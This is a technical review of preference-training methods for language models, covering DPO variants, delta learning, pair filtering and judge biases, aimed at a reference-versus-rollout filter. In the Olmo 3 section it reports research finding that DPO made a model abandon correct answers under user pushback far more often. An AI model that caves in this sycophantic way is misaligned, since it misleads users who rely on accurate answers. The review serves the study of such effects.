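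Asking the same judge again removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking judge and found no measurable gain. Results from Verma and colleagues' panel of six judges suggest that even different models share many errors.

### Judging in both orders

Cao and colleagues judged each pair once, in random order, which turns position bias into random error.

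A short calculation shows how much it would help to keep a pair only if the reference won in both orders. Suppose the reference is better 60% of the time, and the judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons and is right in 90% of the others. Suppose also that its other errors are the same in both orders.

| Procedure | Correct pairs kept per 100 | Wrong pairs kept per 100 | Share correct |
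|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict in random order | 49.2 | 7.2 | 87% |
| Reference must win in both orders | 43.2 | 3.2 | 93% |

The stricter rule removes more than half of the wrong pairs and about an eighth of the correct ones, but requires a second judgment for each pair. It would work better if the judge's other errors varied between the two calls.

Soumik tested a similar rule that records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. But on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Much of that loss would be harmless in a filter, because Soumik counts a tie as an error when one answer is better, whereas a filter just discards the pair.

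A two-order check can discard many pairs. With a basic prompt, it left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs, including those the model itself had called ties. A prompt that added a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 12.5% and raised agreement with human preferences from 58.8% to 69.5%. Better instructions may therefore keep many of the pairs that the check would otherwise discard.

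Neither procedure corrects the formatting bias that Soumik measured. A judge that favors responses with headings will favor them in either position, so the errors this bias causes pass the two-order check and make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

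## Experiments that pair a stronger model's answer with the model's own

Several teams have trained models on pairs of answers without asking a judge which is better, treating the stored answer or the stronger model's answer as the chosen one. Some of the models improved and others became clearly worse. The differences between these experiments help predict what a model will learn from references paired with its own rollouts.

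### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version of this design, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a large set of conversations, and had it answer 50,000 of the UltraChat prompts. In each pair, UltraChat's answer was the chosen example and the model's answer was the rejected one. The team trained the model on these pairs for two passes with what is in effect the DPO loss. The new model then wrote the rejected answers for the next round. Later rounds used 100,000 pairs, combining the newest answers with those from the round before.

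The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after the first round, 62.12 after the second and 63.16 after the fourth. Two more passes of plain SFT added less than a point. Extending the first round did not raise the score as much as running a second round. This suggests that fresh rejected answers helped, although the second round had twice as many pairs.

SPIN paired a stronger model's answers with the model's own, much as Cao and colleagues did for FinTrace. The stronger model's answers came from UltraChat, a set of conversations that OpenAI's Turbo models generated, though Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human.

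One example in the paper is about how commuters travel in Southampton. Before SPIN, the model gave exact but probably invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The stored answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and lists buses as the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model dropped the percentages and opened with a similar disclaimer. It may have learned to be more careful, or only to copy the wording of careful answers.

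In theory, SPIN stops when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the stored ones, because the two sides of a pair then have no systematic difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the model can perform. Before the distributions match, a round can overshoot. In the earlier example, the references used style B 80% of the time and the rollouts 20%, and the optimum at β = 0.5 was 98.5% B. In a second round, the rollouts would use B more often than the references, so training would push B down, back to 20% at the optimum. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, so the correction can be gentler, and Chen and colleagues suggest raising β as the model gets close to the data. FinTrace's rollouts come from a single round, so there is no later round to correct an overshoot.

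### Four datasets from the same prompts

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared pairing a stronger model's answer with the model's own against three alternatives. They built four datasets from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. GPT-4-turbo wrote the stronger answers and the revisions, and judged the model's own answers. The team trained with DPO, SFT on the chosen answers, and two losses of its own, APO-zero and APO-down.

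The table gives the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints. The untrained model scored 41.45.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | DPO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | −5.00 | +2.45 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | +0.55 | +0.65 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
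| Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | +4.00 | +0.65 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | +1.10 | −1.95 | +0.80 | +2.70 |

The first row is the closest to pairing references with rollouts, and DPO made the model worse there. The test has only 988 questions, so chance can move a score by a point or two, and picking the best checkpoint by test score inflates every method's result. But DPO on the first row's pairs also lost 3.10 points on a second version of the test and 2.89 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. The modest result for DPO on revisions is less certain, since it gained 5.05 points on the second version.

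SFT on GPT-4-turbo's answers helped, so the answers themselves weren't bad training data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame the contrast between those answers and the model's own. DPO can lower its loss through any difference between the two, including differences unrelated to quality.

To get a cleaner contrast, the team told GPT-4-turbo to improve Llama's answer as little as possible and copy everything that needed no correction. The overlap in wording between chosen and rejected answers was 43%, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote its own answers. The probabilities of the answers moved in similar ways on both datasets during training, so the training curves alone would not have revealed the large difference in benchmark results.

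Even a minimal revision introduces some of the reviser's habits. In the paper's example, GPT-4-turbo corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". After DPO on the revisions, the model's answers were 966 characters longer on average.

Builders who already have references could, in the same way, ask a strong model to correct the rollout using the reference as a guide. This would be harder for agents than for plain answers. Changing an early tool call changes the response to it and perhaps every later step, so the strong model would have to rerun the rest of the task.

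### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The worked example of DPO included an update that made both answers less likely but still reduced the loss. A short calculation shows when this happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so for a small step

change in log π(y⁺) ∝ ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

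change in log π(y⁻) ∝ g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

The dot product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much making one answer more likely also raises the probability of the other. Two answers to the same prompt often share words and facts, so this product can be large. When it exceeds ‖g⁺‖², pushing the rejected answer's probability down also lowers the chosen answer's. The gap between their log-probabilities still grows, in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², and the DPO loss depends only on that gap.

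Suppose both gradients have length 2 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their dot product is 2. The chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2 units and the rejected one's falls by 2. As the rejected answer becomes less likely, its gradient tends to grow. If its length reaches 6 and the angle stays the same, the dot product becomes 6, and the chosen answer's log-probability now falls by 2 units while the rejected one's falls by 30. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a similar sequence on held-out pairs. The implicit rewards were relatively high early in DPO, but later fell towards the rewards produced by a loss designed to lower the probability of both answers.

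That loss is APO-down, and its counterpart is APO-zero. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the two losses are

APO-zero: −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-down: σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected answer's more. Which method works better depends on how good the chosen answers are compared with the model's own. In the pairs where other models wrote both answers, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and APO-down worked best. On the revisions, which were better than Llama's answers, APO-zero worked best by a wide margin.

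The model lost 1.70 points when trained with APO-zero on pairs whose chosen answers were GPT-4-turbo's own, even though APO-zero seems suited to references, which are normally better than rollouts. Because APO-zero prevents the probability of the chosen answers from falling, such a fall can't fully explain the damage. Preventing it also doesn't stop the model from learning irrelevant differences between the answers.

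### Why one team found harm and another didn't

Pan and colleagues got a much better result from a similar design. They used the best stored answer to each prompt as the chosen answer and the current model's answers as the rejected ones. On 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 37.6, and SFT on the same chosen answers raised it to 35.8. On 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, DPO reached 19.0 and SFT reached 18.7. Their theorem about fresh rollouts predicts this small gap between DPO and SFT.

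| | D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had only done SFT |
| Writer of the chosen answers | GPT-4-turbo | Several models; a reward model picked the best answer |
| Rejected answers | Sampled once, before training | Sampled from the current model |
| Passes through the data | 18 | 2 |
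| Change on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT | +6.99 | +23.1 |
| Change on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | −2.89 | +24.9 |

The number of passes, though the most obvious difference, can't explain the harm on its own. The best of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' 18 checkpoints scored 5 points below the starting model on MixEval-Hard, so the checkpoint after one pass was at least that far below it. That checkpoint came after about 1,800 updates, fewer than the roughly 2,600 in Pan and colleagues' whole run, which also had a higher peak learning rate.

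Reusing old rollouts isn't enough to cause harm either, since SPIN did so within each round and still improved the model. A more likely cause is how much the chosen and rejected answers differed in style. SPIN's model had already done SFT on answers from the same source as its references, so it shared much of their style before preference training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4-turbo came from different companies and had learned different writing styles. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the chosen answers came from several models, so no single model's style distinguished them from the rejected ones. Fresh rollouts would also have weakened the push away from the model's own style, though the paper doesn't report how often the team refreshed them.

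The starting model probably matters too. A finished chat model has already learned much of what preference training can teach, so more training is less likely to improve it and more likely to make it worse. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. A useful test would be to run SFT on GPT-4-turbo's answers and then repeat the experiment in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' first row.

FinTrace resembles SPIN in what seems to be the most important respect, which is that its models did SFT on trajectories from the same source as the preference references, in this case three frontier models. This should have removed some of the difference in style and made severe damage less likely. But the rollouts were fixed and training made about six passes, which could have amplified whatever differences remained.

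Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately, using a reward model to sort five answers per prompt from worst to best. When the chosen answer was the best UltraFeedback answer, the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of the rejected answer's quality. When the rejected answer was the worst one, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answer improved. When they kept the chosen answers the same and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones, the gain was only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

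These results suggest that builders should put more effort into improving references than into finding worse rollouts. But the advantage was smaller on tests without a judge. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, improving the chosen answers raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%. Some of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 may reflect preferences that its judge shares with the reward model.

A few rollouts can still be useful. When the team compared the stored chosen answer with the best of eight samples from the model in 10% of the pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. Raising the share to 20% did not improve the score further. With weaker chosen answers, the gain was at most 2 points.

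### When the chosen answers are weak

Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve. But Geng, Ivison and colleagues showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that training a model to prefer answers no better than its own can still improve it, as long as the rejected answers are worse than the chosen ones. They call this difference in quality the delta.

The simplest experiment measured how training changed the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings moved the average toward three, to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. DPO had taught the model to use more headings rather than to use three. In the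 same way, DPO could turn a reference writer's mild preference for tables or extra tool calls into an extreme one.

The effect also holds for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model that Pan and colleagues used, with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as the chosen examples and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected ones. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had answers from much stronger models and was judged by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Geng and colleagues' model scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got with their best chosen answers, although the two teams generated their test answers differently.

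Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is far weaker than Tülu, gave a smaller gain, but once the chosen answers were about as good as Tülu's own, improving them further added little. A larger delta helped until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Many reference–rollout pairs probably exceed that, so making the rollouts worse would achieve little.

Two of the 21 pairings of Qwen models made Tülu worse: 72B answers chosen over 32B answers, and 72B over 14B. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when both answers are much better than anything the model writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour. The danger is smaller when the rejected answer is a rollout, which is only as good as the model itself.

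Geng and colleagues explain delta learning with a simple classifier. The student, two teachers and the correct solution are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along

c − r

where c and r are vectors of length 1 that point in the directions of the better and worse teacher. Even if c is far from the correct direction, r is further away, so the difference between them points partly the right way. Errors that both teachers make cancel. The other errors remain, but in a space with many dimensions they usually have little to do with the student's own errors, so they do limited harm if training stops in time.

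The same calculation is less encouraging when the student writes the rejected answers, because r is then the student's own direction. Subtracting r at the first step changes the length of the student's vector but not its direction, so only the pull towards c affects accuracy. In this simple setting, training on pairs of a reference and a rollout therefore starts out like imitating the reference. Such pairs mostly lack the benefit of cancelling shared errors, which comes from having two related models write the answers, such as a large and a small model from one family.

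### Reasoning and search

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Decomposing the Delta* that delta learning also works for long reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer maths solutions from a 7B model to those from a 3B model, without checking any answers. Nemotron-8B did about as well as when they trained it with correct solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 as chosen examples and incorrect ones as rejected. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

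Lee and colleagues then took pairs of solutions from a single model and varied which side was correct. The base model scored about 71.1% on maths. Every combination raised the score to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including pairs with a wrong answer chosen over a right one. This is mildly reassuring for datasets like FinTrace, whose references probably include some wrong answers. But training on wrong answers could still teach a model to misread a company's accounts, even if it helps with maths, and gains this small may partly reflect effects of training unrelated to the labels.

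Search agents provide a counterexample. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models (2026)* reports that training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search agent's answers to those of the 3B version lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The paper suggests this happened because the two agents had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so had learned different things. If so, the stronger agent's trajectories may differ from the weaker one's in ways that don't help a third model. References from separate frontier models could have the same problem.

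### Olmo 3 and the transfer of habits

Olmo 3 is the best-documented open model to adopt delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, also pairs answers from models of different ability. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team used Qwen3-32B's answers as the chosen examples and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones. Further SFT on the 32B model's reasoning had made Olmo worse, but DPO raised the 7B model's score from 57.6% to 62.7% on the AIME 2025 maths competition and from 67.8% to 75.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its scores fell by about 2 points on an easier maths test and on an instruction-following test.

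The chat version combined 125,000 pairs of this kind with 125,000 that GPT-4.1 had judged, plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training made the 7B model more likely to abandon a correct answer when told it was wrong. On factual questions that the model could answer correctly, it did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

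The training data contain almost nothing that resembles this situation. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those. But the data do include responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3-32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often. The rate was 35% when Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from these two models, and 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

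They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of writers and predicted how often the trained model gives in from ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the chosen and rejected writers give in. This log ratio explained 76% of the variation. It is a version of the log(p/q) term that the reference-wins filter leaves in the reward, applied to a single habit. SFT on the same chosen answers increased the rate less than half as much, so contrasting them with the rejected answers strengthened the habit much more than imitation did.

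This is the clearest evidence so far that preference training can pass on a writer's habits along with the intended quality. It also means that inspecting the pairs may not reveal those habits. FinTrace's pairs could likewise strengthen a trait of the reference writers that never shows up in their responses to financial queries.

Using more writers may help. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) calculated how well a single habit predicts the label when one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one. If the two writers show the habit at rates p_C and p_R, guessing from the habit alone is right with probability

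½ + ½ · |p_C − p_R|

For style B, with rates of 80% and 20%, this gives 80%, and collecting more pairs doesn't change it. On maths problems, the team measured how well formatting alone could separate chosen from rejected answers. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the score was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

Models trained on such data did poorly. OLMo-2-1B-SFT gained 4.80 points on average from a dataset with many writers and a judge, but lost 0.14 points when single pairs of models rewrote the answers. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results for larger models. The reason is unclear because the two teams used different prompts and writers. The OLMo comparison also changes both the judge and the number of writers, so their effects can't be separated.

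To test the effect of the number of writers separately, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the answer from the higher tier. Three of the four models they trained improved more than with single model pairs, though much less than with the judged dataset. As in Plaut's dataset, some models wrote both chosen and rejected answers. Adding more reference writers to a dataset like FinTrace would make the chosen answers more varied, but the model in training would still write every rejected answer.

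## Experiments on which pairs to keep

The experiments described so far mostly varied who wrote the two answers. The experiments in this section varied which pairs went into training, so they are relevant to the filter's two main rules, which are to drop ties and to drop pairs that the rollout wins.

### Filtered DPO

The closest experiment comes from Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. They start with an ordinary preference dataset and train a small reward model on it. Each pass through the data then has four steps:

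1. The current model writes a new answer to every prompt still in the dataset.
2. The reward model scores the new answer and the pair's chosen answer.
3. If the new answer scores higher, the pair leaves the dataset for good.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with the usual DPO loss.

Like the reference-wins filter, this removes a pair when the model's own answer beats the chosen one, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer worse answers than it already writes.

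On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the team trained small Pythia models on answers the models had written themselves. The chosen answer was the better of two samples in half of the pairs and the best of 16 in the other half. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on this mixture did about as well as ordinary DPO on data in which every chosen answer was the best of 16.

The team then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, replacing some of the original answers with answers from the SFT model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's, averaged over three runs.

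| Data | Original answers | DPO | Filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 25% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness | 50% | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmlessness | 25% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmlessness | 50% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

GPT-4o was not used in the filtering, so these gains are not just the result of the reward model giving high scores to its own selections. Two people also compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred filtered DPO 66% of the time for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness. However, Morimura and colleagues compared their method with DPO on the full dataset, not with DPO on a dataset from which the same number of pairs had been removed at random.

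The method differs from the reference-wins filter in two ways. One is that the model's new answer only decides whether a pair stays, and never becomes the rejected example. This changes what the filter rewards. Suppose that one model wrote both answers in every pair, as on AlpacaFarm, and let k(a) be the chance that answer a scores at least as high as a new answer. A pair with a as the chosen answer survives with probability k(a), whatever the rejected answer is. The filter therefore multiplies the odds of a over b by k(a)/k(b), and the implicit reward becomes

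s + log k

where s is the score behind the original labels. If one answer would match or beat 80% of new answers and another only 20%, the filter multiplies the odds between them by 4. But k depends only on the reward model's score, so the extra term favours what the reward model likes. The reference-wins filter instead adds log(p/q), which favours whatever the reference writer does more often than the model.

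The other difference is that filtered DPO repeats the check as the model improves. Cao and colleagues judged each pair once and then trained for about six passes, so by the end the model may have become better than some of the references. However, filtered DPO uses the same reward model for every check, so a chosen answer that the reward model overrates can pass all of them. Morimura and colleagues give this as the likely reason that their filter caught a shrinking share of the pairs it should have removed. Repeating the reference-wins filter with the same judge could likewise increase the share of kept pairs that the judge got wrong.

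Another experiment dropped a pair only if the new answer won by some margin. This made the removals more accurate, but the trained models were generally worse. At least in this experiment, dropping too many pairs was better than dropping too few.

Their explanation for why weak chosen answers do so much damage doesn't carry over to reference–rollout pairs. For a small update, the change in an answer's probability is roughly

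Δπ(y) ≈ π(y) · Δlog π(y)

If the two log-probabilities change by equal amounts, the more likely answer's probability changes more. Morimura and colleagues say that the chosen answer is usually the more likely one as DPO progresses. But when the rejected answer is a rollout, it usually starts out far more likely than the reference. In the worked example with log-probabilities of −50 and −40, it was about 22,000 times as likely. Experiments that varied the quality of references directly are therefore better evidence for using good ones.

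### References that lose

In translation, references often lose to model outputs, so dropping the pairs that the rollout wins would remove many pairs. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared human reference translations with those of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on 2,009 sentences for each of ten translation directions between English and five other languages. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated each translation without comparing it to a reference.

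| Share of translations rated above the human reference | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA, into English | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4, into English | 79% | 54% |
| ALMA, from English | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4, from English | 49% | 38% |

If ALMA were the model being trained, the reference-wins filter would drop at least 60% of the pairs for translation into English with one scoring model and 73% with the other. The scoring models may favour machine translations for reasons unrelated to quality, but some references are clearly flawed. One translates a Chinese sentence about Haiti's electoral council as "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" without explaining the abbreviation.

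The team scored all three translations of each sentence, then used the highest-scoring one as the chosen example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example. A translation by ALMA could therefore be chosen over the human reference. References account for only 17% to 27% of the preference data, depending on the language.

This selection wasn't enough to make ordinary DPO work. The average KIWI-XXL score for translations from English fell slightly, from 82.66 to 82.07. The team's own loss, which omits the starting model and adds an SFT term on the chosen translation, raised it to 85.74. Adding the SFT term to ordinary DPO also helped a lot. On 400 Chinese sentences, human raters gave ALMA an average of 4.86 out of 6 before training with the new loss and 5.16 after it.

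These results show that rollout wins can be common and that builders can use them. They don't show how much using them helps, because the main experiments don't include a model trained with the human reference always as the chosen response.

Agents have the same problem when the expert is another model. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) considers tasks where the expert often fails and rejects the assumption that the expert is always right.

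### Pairs chosen by outcome

When builders can check a task's result, they don't need a judge. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), the whole-trajectory method that Chen and Yuille later used as a comparison. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat by SFT on expert trajectories. The agent then attempted each training task once, and the environment gave the result a reward between 0 and 1. Whichever trajectory earned the higher reward, the expert's or the agent's, became the chosen example, and the team dropped pairs with equal rewards.

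The tasks were online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld). The middle column below shows a version of SFT that adds the agent's own successful attempts to the expert data. All figures are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | SFT | SFT with the agent's successes | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
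| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

ETO did best on all five tests, and by the widest margin on the new ScienceWorld variations. It treats two ALFWorld trajectories as tied if both finish the task, however different they look. A judge like FinTrace's, with criteria such as coherence and efficient tool use, might still pick a winner, and the pair would then train the model on a difference that had no effect on the result.

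However, an outcome check doesn't remove the reference writer's habits from the data. Most of the chosen trajectories probably came from the experts, and GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in many of them. The agent could therefore learn GPT-4's style along with better actions, although the style would earn no reward in these tests.

Song and colleagues don't make clear how they handled cases where the agent beat the expert. Their rule would make the agent's trajectory the chosen one, but elsewhere they describe every pair as an expert success and an agent failure. The agent could have beaten the expert on WebShop, where they accepted GPT-4 trajectories with any reward above 0.7, but they don't report how often it did.

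One experiment used pairs made only from the agent's own attempts. On WebShop, Llama-2 scored 17.9 with no training and 12.5 after DPO on its own better and worse attempts. SFT on its successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and adding DPO after that raised it to 51.2. A model's own successful attempts can therefore be useful chosen examples, but here DPO helped only once the model was fairly competent.

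A second round of ETO helped on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but performance fell from the third round on. On ALFWorld, the agent already did worse after the second round than with SFT alone. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories. Filtered DPO drops outdated chosen answers, whereas ETO keeps an expert trajectory for as long as the agent earns a lower reward.

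The team also tried pairing single actions instead of whole trajectories. With the same settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3, and gentler settings raised it only to 62.8. They judged each action by the final reward of the attempt that followed, which is a noisy measure of one step. Chen and Yuille's single-action method avoids that noise by treating the expert's action as correct.

### How large the gap should be

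Dropping ties removes the pairs with the smallest difference in quality. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this difference in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt from the model in training and scored them with a reward model. They then picked seven answers per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers give 21 possible pairings, and they trained four models on each, making 84 DPO runs in all. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for answer length.

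Pairs worked badly when the chosen and rejected answers had similar scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was 34.6% with a rejected answer one standard deviation above the mean and 48.2% with one two standard deviations below it. When the gap was very small, the training loss barely fell, which suggests that the model couldn't tell the two answers apart.

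Pairing the best of 200 answers with the worst, which gives the largest gap, produced the lowest training loss but a win rate about 3 points below that of the best pairing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Xu and colleagues' translation experiments also found that translations with crude mistakes make poor rejected examples. When they replaced natural rejected translations with copies of the chosen one in which they had deleted and swapped words, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13. The reference-wins filter sets no upper limit on the gap.

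Xiao and colleagues recommend a simpler recipe that uses the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, though, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected answer's exact position may not matter much.

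None of the 84 runs made a model worse than it was before DPO. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO did harm when GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers and Llama wrote the rejected ones. The results probably differ because one model wrote both answers in each of Xiao and colleagues' pairs, so a poorly chosen pair could waste training but couldn't lead the model to pick up another model's habits.

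Ties can be useful if the loss accounts for them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding them to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse. DPO cannot represent a tie, so it has to treat one of two equally good answers as the winner. The paper replaces the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that also assign a probability to a tie, which is highest when the two scores are equal. Training on a tie then pulls the implicit rewards of the two answers together. With these losses, adding ties did not cause the same drop in quality. Ties could be especially useful for reference–rollout pairs, because training on a tie teaches the model that the differences between the two writers earned no reward on that prompt.

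The choice of prompts matters as well as the gap. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of the model's own answers, and found that including difficult prompts slightly lowered performance. Keeping only pairs where the reference wins shifts a dataset towards difficult prompts. This may be less harmful when the chosen answer is a good reference, since the paper's pairs came from a model that produced few good answers to these prompts. But building better pairs for the difficult prompts didn't help in that study.

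### Random selection

All of these methods need scores or verdicts before they can select a pair. Oh and colleagues tested whether it helps to select pairs before a judge labels them. Their active method picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. They compared this method with random selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels.

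Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each update took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was preventing collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. A few collapsed runs caused most of that difference, which was much smaller for the stronger models. The experiments covered only one active method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

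This result doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, who based their selection on the reward model's scores. It also gives little evidence about whether to drop pairs in which the judge preferred the rollout, because both methods in Oh and colleagues' experiments used the judge's preferred answer as the chosen one.

The result suggests that any filter should have to beat a random sample of the same size. *MetaCurate* (2026) makes this comparison for coding-agent trajectories. It uses a filter that a language model revises to match a judge's preferences. Qwen 3.5 9B reached 60.3% when trained on the data this filter selected, compared with 58.7% for a random selection and 59.8% for the best alternatives.

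Without such a control, an effect of selection is easy to misread. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) trained a model to detect polarising text. DPO on 330 pairs raised its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.780 to 0.789, but 721 pairs lowered it to 0.764. With 721 pairs, missed cases fell from 158 to 64, while false alarms doubled from 137 to 274. The paper attributes the lower score to noise in the pairs and recommends filtering them with a judge, but the change in errors looks more like a learned bias towards answering "polarising" than the effect of random noise. A filter that checked each pair separately might not have corrected that bias.

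### A four-arm comparison

The evidence fairly consistently supports dropping ties when using the ordinary DPO loss. It is less clear what to do when the rollout beats the reference. Filtered DPO suggests that a reference the model can already beat shouldn't be the chosen example, but it doesn't show whether to delete the pair or reverse its label. Xu et al. and LLM-jp-4 allow the model's own answer to be the chosen example, but neither compared this with deleting the pair.

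No published experiment seems to have compared the reference-wins filter with unfiltered pairs or with pairs labelled according to the judge's verdict. An experiment could train the same SFT model in four ways, using the same prompts and one pair per prompt. The last column applies the earlier calculation to style B, which appears in 80% of references and 20% of rollouts and which the judge favours by 3 to 1.

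| Arm | Which pairs | Chosen example | Predicted implicit reward | Odds for style B in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Reference wins only | Reference | log(p/q) + s | 48 to 1 |
| No filter | Wins by either side | Reference | log(p/q) | 16 to 1 |
| Follow the verdict | Wins by either side | The judge's pick | s | 3 to 1 |
| Coin flip | Wins by either side | Random | 0 | 1 to 1 |

The coin-flip arm measures what DPO training does when the labels carry no information. It is worth including because Lee and colleagues saw small gains on maths even when they labelled wrong answers as preferred over right ones. Comparing "filter" with "follow the verdict" would show the effect of removing pairs in which the judge preferred the rollout.

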